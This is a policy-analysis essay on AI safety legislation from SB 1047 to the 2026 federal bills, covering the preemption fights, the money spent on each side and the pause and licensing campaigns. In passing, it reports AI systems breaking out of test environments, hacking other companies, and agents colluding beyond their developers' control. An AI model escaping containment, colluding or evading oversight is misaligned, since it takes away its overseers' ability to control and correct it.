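| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same as SB 53 | Frontier developers; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
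| Duty of care or liability | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk; damages | None, but must follow own framework | Appropriate safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | None, but must follow own framework | None, but must follow own framework |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
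| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees in safety roles | None | None | Employees |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

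The penalties fell further than the table suggests. Under SB 1047, the maximum for the cheapest model covered would have been roughly $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same figures that New York's legislature chose. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which the companies it covers can easily afford.

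The final laws also differ from SB 1047 in which developers they cover. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues point out in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* that most AI developers do not yet have much revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models and escape most of the duties in the final laws, though SB 1047 would have covered it.

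### The failed bill as a cause of SB 53

People who favour ambitious proposals can argue that SB 1047 gained influence through its veto, and the dates support them. Newsom created the working group in his veto message, so the evidence linking the bill to the group is unusually strong. The group's report then shaped SB 53. In the arguments recorded by the California Senate Rules Committee, the Secure AI Project matched SB 53's provisions to four of the report's recommendations, often quoting its words. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the same account, although a sponsor would naturally stress that his bill came from the governor's own experts.

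The report also changed Newsom's situation. With his 2024 veto, he rejected the work of a senator and some advocacy groups, but a veto a year later would have meant rejecting advice he had commissioned from a panel led partly by a critic of the first bill.

SB 1047 probably led Newsom to commission the panel, or at least to do so sooner. He was rejecting a popular bill in September 2024 and needed to show that he took the problem seriously, and a panel on catastrophic risks from the largest models is a fairly specific thing to commission. He might have asked for such advice without the bill, since he had already ordered state agencies to study generative AI in September 2023, and by 2025 any governor of California would have found the technology hard to ignore.

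This supports asking for a lot, but not refusing to settle for less. If Wiener and his sponsors had rejected SB 53 as too great a retreat from the duty of care, California would probably still have no such law. They combined parts of both strategies by making an ambitious request first and, when it failed, returning with a modest one.

### Whether a narrower bill could have passed in 2024

Incrementalists can reply that the ambitious bill wasted a year. The legislature was never the main obstacle, since the Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, almost the same as for SB 1047. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, and the most obvious difference between them was that SB 53 had no duty of care, release ban or new liability. Incrementalists can argue that he might have signed the 2024 bill if Wiener had left those out.

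Newsom's stated reasons for the veto only partly fit this. SB 53 addresses his worry about rigid rules, because it sets no safety standards that could become outdated and requires a yearly review of its definitions. But his complaint that SB 1047 singled out large models applies at least as well to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test. Either Newsom no longer minded this by 2025, or it was never his main objection.

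Other conditions had also changed by September 2025. Most leading developers had signed a European code of practice that committed them to having safety frameworks, so a law requiring frameworks would add little to what they already had to do. The working group had reported that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control was growing, even in the three months between its draft and final reports. A transparency bill in 2024 would have had neither the code nor the report to support it.

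No such bill reached Newsom in 2024, so this reading can't be tested directly. It probably would have had a better chance than SB 1047 because it would have lacked the most controversial provisions. But much of the opposition might have been just as strong, since companies that had not yet seen a harsher bill would have had less reason to see disclosure as mild. If it had passed, disclosure rules would have taken effect about a year earlier and covered the models released in 2025.

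### What moderation bought

A more cynical view is that moderation gains advocates nothing because industry fights weaker bills too, and it did fight these. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Meta set up a political fund in California. Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI co-founder backed another new fund, Leading the Future, which later ran advertisements against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, when he was running for Congress. According to the sponsors' statement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), opponents spent millions trying to kill or weaken the act.

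Late concessions did not win over the trade groups either. On 9 September 2025, after legislators had removed the audits from SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and six other organisations still formally opposed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Transformer, "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy."

But the opposition was much weaker than before. SB 53 had eight registered opponents on that date, compared with 165 for SB 1047. Companies complained mostly in private meetings rather than in newspapers. Anthropic, which had been cautious about the 2024 bill, endorsed SB 53, and Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had recently left the Trump White House, thought the new bill might be worth passing. Moderating the bill made Newsom willing to sign it, though some opposition remained.

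The drawback of moderation became clearer in New York. Once California had a weak law, SB 53, companies could ask other states to match it, and Hochul largely agreed, which limited how strict New York's law became. The sponsors still got stricter terms than California's on deadlines, fines and oversight. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes these terms as a compromise reached after Hochul had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text or veto it. Starting with a tougher bill seems to have helped, because the sponsors would have had nothing extra to bargain over if the legislature had passed a copy of SB 53 in June.

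Illinois legislators treated the earlier laws more as a minimum, taking the texts from California and New York and adding the audits that both states had dropped. TechNet objected that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI supported the bill anyway (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). One of its officials had told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could help set a national direction. In 2025, less than a year before backing the Illinois bill, the company had sought a way around California's less strict rules.

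These laws are the best evidence so far for the ratchet effect in AI policy, stronger than anything the 2023 executive order produced. Each law made the next easier to write and harder to call radical. But the ratchet effect can't be the only cause, because Anthropic announced its Mythos model while the Illinois bill was under debate, and the bill's House sponsor alluded to the model when Pritzker signed it.

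State laws are also not yet as strong as SB 1047 would have been. Its auditors would have started in 2026 and checked whether companies were meeting a legal duty to take reasonable care, while Illinois's auditors will start two years later and check whether companies follow frameworks they wrote themselves. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois bill, acknowledged that a company could do everything its framework promised and still release something risky.

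### Effects on what companies do

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it is the only one of the three laws that has had time to change what companies do. Its effect is hard to measure because it mostly requires what companies were already doing voluntarily. According to the statute, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently. Anthropic, for example, published a framework for the California law in December 2025, but it had kept a voluntary safety policy since 2023. The new framework shows that Anthropic complied with the law, but it is only weak evidence that the company became more careful.

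The more important change is that a large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own framework. Previously it mainly risked embarrassment. This should make companies keep their promises more reliably, but it also gives them a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate. Comparing the frameworks that companies published before and after January 2026 would show which effect is larger.

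Enforcing a law takes staff as well as legal powers. While legislators were debating SB 53, California's Department of Justice told them that it could carry out the bill only with extra money. It expected to need eight people, at a cost of about $2 million a year.

Much of the best evidence will stay confidential. Companies send summaries of their internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly report on serious incidents. A report listing few incidents would not prove that little went wrong, because companies do not have to report the theft of model weights unless someone was hurt.

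## The refusal of a federal deal on AI law, 2025 to 2026

Some members of Congress have been trying since 2025 to preempt all of these state laws. Safety groups have had to decide what they would accept in return for giving up state regulation. In 2025 Republicans offered them almost nothing. In June 2026 a bipartisan group offered federal audits, incident reports and money for a testing agency, and prominent safety groups still refused.

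### The 2025 moratorium

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. They used budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but excludes provisions that have little effect on the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains that the Senate Commerce Committee got around this restriction by making the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that by late June the condition applied to a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, though Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, feared that a loophole would put $42 billion at risk. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's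 *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

Democrats and some very conservative Republicans opposed the moratorium, and outside groups lobbied alongside them. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push for it, tried to split the opposition by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. They agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years. Cantwell called the new version "just another giveaway to tech companies" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, and Blackburn soon stopped supporting it. She feared it would let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Axios, 2025). She wanted Congress to pass federal laws on children's online safety and privacy before it blocked state ones.

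On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Blackburn sponsored the amendment with Cantwell, Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the provision had no chance of passing once Blackburn had abandoned the compromise, and even Cruz voted to drop it. Refusing the compromise still mattered, because some kind of moratorium might well have become law if its critics had settled for five years.

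The vote helped state laws survive, though it isn't a tangible win. California enacted SB 53 three months later, but the moratorium might not have prevented that, since the state could have given up the money. In September, Cruz said the idea of a moratorium was "not at all dead" (Whitford, 2025, *State AI law moratorium proposal ‘not at all dead’*). By November, Republicans were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

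The fight also allied safety groups with others who cared much more about children, jobs or copyright than about catastrophic risk. Few of those allies had any reason to trade state laws for better oversight of frontier models.

### What the Great American AI Act offered

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. According to Bullock, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wrote that Anthropic's Mythos announcement had motivated her to support one. On 4 June 2026 they and four colleagues from both parties released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The main part of the 269-page draft was a federal version of the state laws on frontier developers, and other parts dealt with schools, job statistics and fraud.

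The draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. The framework would have to cover models that a company used only internally, including the chance that one would evade human oversight. The deadlines for reporting incidents would be the same as California's. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that most of the disclosure duties closely tracked the state laws.

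The audits were more ambitious. Twice a year, a private auditor licensed by CAISI would have checked whether a company was obeying the law and whether its framework was good enough. Illinois will let companies choose and pay their own auditors under a loosely worded standard, and Bullock expects those auditors to compete by being lenient. CAISI could have written conflict-of-interest rules and revoked a lax auditor's licence. The Commerce Department could also have set a minimum quality for the frameworks, which Bullock thought necessary because xAI, Elon Musk's company, complies with California's law by publishing a few general remarks.

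It was less clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argued that the draft was enforceable, because a state or federal attorney general could go to court over a product that an auditor judged too dangerous to release. Bullock thought that the enforcement powers were too vague and that a company might be able to hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the advice.

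In exchange, the draft would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized". Bullock wrote that if the draft affected only those laws, the trade would be "a very reasonable compromise", and most of the AI safety community would probably support the bill or stay neutral.

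But Bullock expected courts to read the clause more broadly. The Supreme Court had earlier held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain pig meat, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which states may not regulate. By the same logic, a state law that companies can obey only by training their models differently would regulate development, however the state worded it. Texas's AI law, a Colorado law and California's rule on disclosing training data would almost certainly be preempted, and child-safety rules for chatbots might be too. Bullock worried most about the laws that states would be unable to pass from 2027 to 2029, when more obvious dangers might make legislators bolder.

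The draft would have funded CAISI for three years, but the agency's authority would also have ended three years after enactment. This weakens the ratchet argument for taking the deal. Congress would probably have been reluctant to close a working agency, but companies would have fought just as hard to renew preemption, and both would have come up for renewal at about the same time.

### The campaign against the draft

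Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, started advertising in Trahan's home state in the same week, urging her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". The ads began before she released the draft, so ARI had decided to fight preemption before the public could read what she had obtained in exchange. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that it did not justify overriding the states.

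In *The Flood*, a July essay on political spending, Leicht wrote that the advertisements did not mention the draft's safety provisions and focused on preemption, which they linked to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. The advertisements may have been effective, but viewers could not tell from them that the draft was an AI safety bill.

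Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* reports that ARI also released a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers of both parties in 42 states. The lawmakers warned that the clause could reach laws on copyright, privacy and discrimination, and that companies would use it in court against measures it was never meant to block. They also said the draft offered no federal framework to replace the state protections. That criticism was fair for discrimination and privacy but wrong for catastrophic risk, where the draft would have replaced state rules with stricter ones.

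ARI's position was neither clearly incremental nor clearly hard-line. ARI did not demand a pause or a ban, and it did not object to partial measures in principle, but it refused to accept preemption in return for this draft.

The draft had many other opponents. House Democrats' AI commission said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found resistance to preemption among Republicans too, including the Texas conservative Chip Roy. The trade group NetChoice supported the effort in general but disliked the audits. Neither sponsor seemed to have the backing of party leaders. Leicht, who liked the draft, conceded that it "was never going to pass anyway", so the safety groups probably did not stop a bill that would otherwise have become law.

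### Whether to repair it or wait

Bullock and Leicht both wanted safety groups to engage with the draft, though for different reasons. Bullock thought Congress should not pass it as written, because the preemption would do more harm than the rest would do good. But Bullock also considered it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, and wanted its drafters to narrow the preemption and its critics to help them or offer a serious alternative. The argument depends on how long it takes to build a competent regulator. If AI creates a national security emergency within a few years, the federal government will have to deal with it, and an agency can't hire experts and learn to write technical rules in a few months.

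Leicht was more concerned that the next member of Congress who took catastrophic risk seriously but disagreed with the safety groups about copyright or labour might see what happened to Trahan and reasonably decide to leave AI alone. Leicht also thought the coalition from the moratorium fight was good at blocking proposals but poorly suited to bargaining, because its labour and child-safety members would never give up state powers in exchange for narrow rules on frontier models.

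The case for waiting was that the terms would keep improving. As Leicht reconstructs it, public interest in AI was growing and states were passing stronger laws, so safety groups would gain bargaining power each month. Preemption would have stopped the states just as they were making progress. Bullock offers some support for this argument, noting that state laws had proved far easier to pass than federal ones and that a federal deal might lock in an inadequate standard indefinitely.

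The two sides disagree mainly about timing. Waiting is sensible if Congress will make a better offer before dangerous models arrive, but much riskier if the models arrive first or if the next offer includes preemption without the audits.

### The offers after June

A better offer came within seven weeks, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill containing the draft's rules for frontier models. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think-tank that liked the bill, it would override new state laws only on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, and mostly leave states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. This was close to the one-for-one trade that Bullock had called reasonable. Groups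 including Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, praised the bill in statements collected by Capitol Releases.

It still did not become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

Attention then moved to the Senate, where Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a Semafor report in which people said the bill was motivated mainly by the resignation of an Anthropic researcher. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could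 block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. In California, Newsom had vetoed a bill with similar provisions two years earlier. The Senate bill would also have overridden state AI laws.

On 16 September a coalition set out its minimum terms in a letter to the Senate that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The coalition wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine models, and states to keep the power to go further. The letter said Congress should not give up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, but also Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

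By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not vote before the November election. It is hard to say how much the coalition's conditions contributed. The reported disputes were about who would run the safety tests and how far the bill should go, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that Cantwell had raised her own concerns before the letter appeared. Still, this was a more serious offer to lose than the June draft, since the Senate majority leader was one of its negotiators.

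Safety advocates had a clearer effect on a company's proposal in October. Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous model harder to stop. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Public criticism evidently influenced the company, though lawmakers had not adopted its draft.

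Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms and will take over in January 2027. Within a month of the vote, three stricter bills were on offer. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | State laws | Standards and testing | Power to stop a model |
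|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Blocks laws on AI development for three years | Licensed private auditors, twice a year | Disputed |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Overrides new laws on frontier audits, incident reports and risk disclosure | Private auditors | Officials can suspend development or deployment |
| Senate draft, September | Overrides state AI laws | Duty of care; senators disagreed about who would test | Yes, with a right to go to court |
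| Revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | Keeps stronger laws | Private verifiers; no binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft, December | Keeps stronger laws | Government standards, with government evaluators inside companies | Yes, including emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act, December | Keeps stronger laws | Private verifiers; a licence before release | Yes |

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Jacobs called the act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause to third parties through unintended actions.

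The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to address the pace of development directly. CAISI could require a company to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". The inputs presumably include computing power, so the agency might cap how much a company uses for its next model. It could also require a set level of human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people directing them.

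Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. This would have looked like a hard-line demand in 2023, but it is milder than the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September.

### What improved the terms

Safety groups can point out that they attacked broad preemption in June, that the same sponsors narrowed it in July, and that it was gone from all three leading bills by December. Scott Peters, a sponsor in both June and July, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that he had backed the first draft to develop a better bill, and that thanks to researchers, experts and civil society groups, "that process worked".

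The July change is good evidence that criticism affected the bill. Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week, but her colleagues could hardly have redesigned the bill in a few days. The Commerce Department's June action against Anthropic may have made them want stronger oversight, though it gave them no obvious reason to leave states more power. It is less clear that refusing a deal caused the change, because the sponsors had asked for comments, and people like Bullock, who wanted to repair the draft, requested much the same change as people who wanted to defeat it. The advertisements probably made the request harder to ignore.

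Security incidents better explain why the bills became stricter about the models themselves. Jacobs justified hers by pointing to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and Beyer cited recent incidents and expert warnings. Senator Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) about researchers losing control of AI agents that had colluded. Advocates had warned about such incidents for years, and Schiff says he had been listening, but most of his colleagues had also heard the warnings and acted only after the incidents.

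Incidents alone do not explain the end of preemption, because the Senate negotiators still wanted it in September, after a summer with many incidents. They combined it with a duty of care and a power to block models. Alarm about AI made senators willing to regulate companies more strictly, but it did not make Cruz more supportive of state regulation.

The election and the choice of sponsors explain much of the rest. Obernolte, who had wanted preemption for years, is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. Schiff is also legislating without a Republican partner. A bill without preemption is easier to write when nobody involved is asking for it, so the December terms partly reflect the loss of a compromise partner. Maloy, an important exception, wanted Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards, a Republican argument that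 had also helped defeat the moratorium. Public opinion may have encouraged all of them. A poll by Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down, although lawmakers had written these bills before the poll came out.

Refusing a deal probably did more to protect state laws than to strengthen the federal rules. It also kept the question open until incidents and an election changed what politicians would offer. The safety groups had expected time to help them, and the proposals did move in their favor. But no proposal has gone beyond the second stage of the scale, changes to a text, so none counts as a tangible win. Any bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has tried to curb state AI laws.

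### The money behind each side

Threats carry more weight when the advocates making them have money for elections. ARI has ties to Public First, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Public First's main rival is Leading the Future, an industry-backed fund.

Both spent heavily on the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, was a candidate. Leicht puts the money behind Bores at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom Leicht describes as the presumptive nominee from the start. The money was not enough to elect a well-known safety advocate, but Leading the Future may not have caused his defeat, because Lasher might have won without any outside spending. The race also made Bores better known and drew national attention to the technology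 industry's role in elections.

Leicht thought a worse effect of the spending was that it made politicians avoid AI. Party leaders were encouraging members to take no position, and candidates were avoiding the subject because any stance could draw spending from one side and then the other. Supporters of the spending could answer that if nobody had opposed Leading the Future, it would have gained a reputation for ending careers.

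In the months after the advertisements against Trahan and the Bores race, several legislators proposed AI safety laws, and Trahan returned with a bill that met one of her critics' main demands. This counts against the strongest version of Leicht's worry, since one would expect fewer proposals if those events had badly frightened legislators. The narrower version is harder to test, because it concerns moderates who might have offered a different compromise and decided not to. So far Maloy is the only Republican publicly attached to any of the three bills.

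### The cost of waiting

Refusing the June draft lost little in the short term if the draft had almost no chance of passing. A law enacted that summer could have authorised CAISI's first $100 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, when the agency was already in poor condition. On the other hand, state laws remain in place.

The gap in federal law also leaves more to the president's discretion. The Center for American Progress argued in August that the administration's steps since April amounted to a licensing regime. On 4 August five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). A company that faces an abrupt order has little idea what would satisfy the government, and the public can't tell whether officials are stopping the most dangerous models or just the ones that happened to alarm them.

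Waiting also uses up time the stricter bills would need. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the act's other provisions would take 18 months to take effect. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the limits on the pace of development could not begin until about December 2028.

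## Campaigns for licensing, a pause or a ban on superintelligence

The safety groups that turned down a federal deal in 2026 wanted stronger oversight of AI development, but few of them insisted on stopping it. Since 2023 other campaigners have gone further, calling for licences for large models, a pause, or a ban on superintelligence. By late 2026 they had won a lot of attention and bills in two legislatures, but no law.

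### The letters of 2023

FLI published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No major laboratory paused. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, announced a new AI company within four months, which gave critics a reason to doubt the motives behind the letter.

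Politicians noticed the letter. At a Senate hearing in May, a senator asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a pause. Altman rejected it but recommended a new agency to license the most capable models. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework under which an independent body would issue licences. Licensing therefore had respectable backers within six months of the letter, although Congress never passed it. The letter may have helped, but senators were also reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a request for regulation from the head of a leading company probably reassured them more than a petition did.

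Eliezer Yudkowsky had refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. A week later he published the *Time* article that raised the possibility of air strikes on data centres. The next day a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the briefing room laughed.

The article did not quickly stop other advocates from getting meetings. Akash got dozens in May and June, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement two months after the article appeared. Any serious damage must have come later, when opponents cited its discussion of air strikes to argue against milder ideas, as Levin heard them do. By then the AI industry was also lobbying hard against regulation, so it is difficult to know how much the article added to the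 opposition.

The one-sentence extinction statement ranked the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and proposed no policy. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded publicly within days. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech to the European Parliament. Campaigners were still using it in 2026 to show legislators that the fear of extinction was respectable. This supports Levin's advice to separate warnings from demands. But it is hard to credit the statement with any particular policy, because its signatories could favour anything from a ban to a bigger research budget.

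### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group, responded to the alarm about AI in 2023 by writing a model bill for a licensing system. The bill included independent auditors to evaluate models, security rules for hardware, tougher liability and emergency powers for the government. The group knew this was ambitious, so each year it also published a plan of smaller requests. The 2025 plan covered whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and planning for frontier AI. The group was hard-line in its main request but willing to accept much less.

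In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff, ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers, and endorsed about a dozen bills. No member of Congress is known to have introduced the licensing bill, but the group says congressional offices accepted its edits to three of their draft bills. The edits included wider powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials.

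That influence was at the second stage of the scale, changes to a text, and it came from improving other people's bills, which is ordinary incremental work. The licensing bill may have helped indirectly by showing that the staff had thought about the subject in detail, but it may also have made some offices wary. A former staff member who reviewed the group's record concluded that nobody really knows what impact it had.

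The group closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Former staff partly blame funders. They point out that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, that the field employs at least three policy researchers for every advocate, and that the major funders have hired far more academic researchers than people with advocacy experience. Funders worried that an advocacy group could use up policymakers' limited patience, make the issue partisan or entrench a bad law.

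People familiar with the funding decisions also gave a simpler explanation, that the group had made mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early. The former staff member gave these problems more weight after talking to people who knew the funders. A general bias against advocacy can't fully explain what happened, because at least one large funder supported the group and other advocacy organisations survived. The Secure AI Project helped pass SB 53 in California a few months after the Center for AI Policy closed. But passing a disclosure law in a friendly state legislature is much easier than passing licensing in Congress, so the comparison doesn't show that a better-run group would have succeeded.

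The closure is weak evidence against asking for licences, since few of the reported complaints were about that request. Its timing was more unfortunate. The executive director had not expected Congress to pass the bill soon, and the plan was mainly to have a draft that people had already heard of when a crisis made legislators want one. The Mythos announcement came about a year after the group closed, and Schiff proposed licences in the MONITOR Act in December 2026. It isn't clear whether anyone involved had used the group's draft.

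### Protests and private briefings

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests and volunteer lobbying for an international pause on the most powerful AI systems. Its best-known result in a legislature came from a much smaller request. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by PauseAI's British branch, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety promise. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information about it. The signatories asked Google to keep its existing commitments, so a politician could sign without supporting a pause. The episode reached the attention stage.

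ControlAI, the group whose campaign plan Alfour devised, has relied mostly on private meetings. Its staff had no existing connections to British parliamentarians when they began contacting them in December 2024. They explained the risk of extinction and asked each person to sign a public statement. The number of signatories had passed 100 by December 2025, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, and reached 125 by 5 May 2026, with 93 from the House of Commons or the House of Lords and the rest from the devolved legislatures.

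The fullest account of how ControlAI got these signatures comes from lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI and includes some of its staff. About three people did the British parliamentary work and held more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters signed afterwards. ControlAI's mailing list produced over 10,000 emails from the public, but these led to only about five to ten signatures. Politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more receptive than average, so the success rate would be lower across Parliament.

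The statement's wording matters more than the number of signatories. They agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems. They don't ask for a ban or commit to a particular bill. A Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to keep its own promise. lgonza and the co-author rate this as a high-level request, which seems generous, though it was unusual for a politician to mention superintelligence at all.

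They also compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and find that it recruited parliamentarians unusually fast for its size. But their comparison shows that a count of supporters predicts little. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won the support of 246 parliamentarians over five and a half years, and its bill has not become law. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law in the mid-2000s, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Friends of the Earth had far more staff and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs, and climate change was already a familiar issue.

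British governments largely control which bills pass, so ministers matter more than backbenchers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and roughly one with ControlAI. However, ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office and, according to its *Campaign Statement*, gave it a full draft bill written with the help of parliamentary lawyers.

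ControlAI got closest to legislation with another fairly modest request. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the group, proposed amending a government cybersecurity bill to let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, and ControlAI advised on the text. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

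The group has also worked abroad. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026, and that this work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. These are good results for getting lawmakers' attention, much like Akash's in Washington.

### From a petition to two bills

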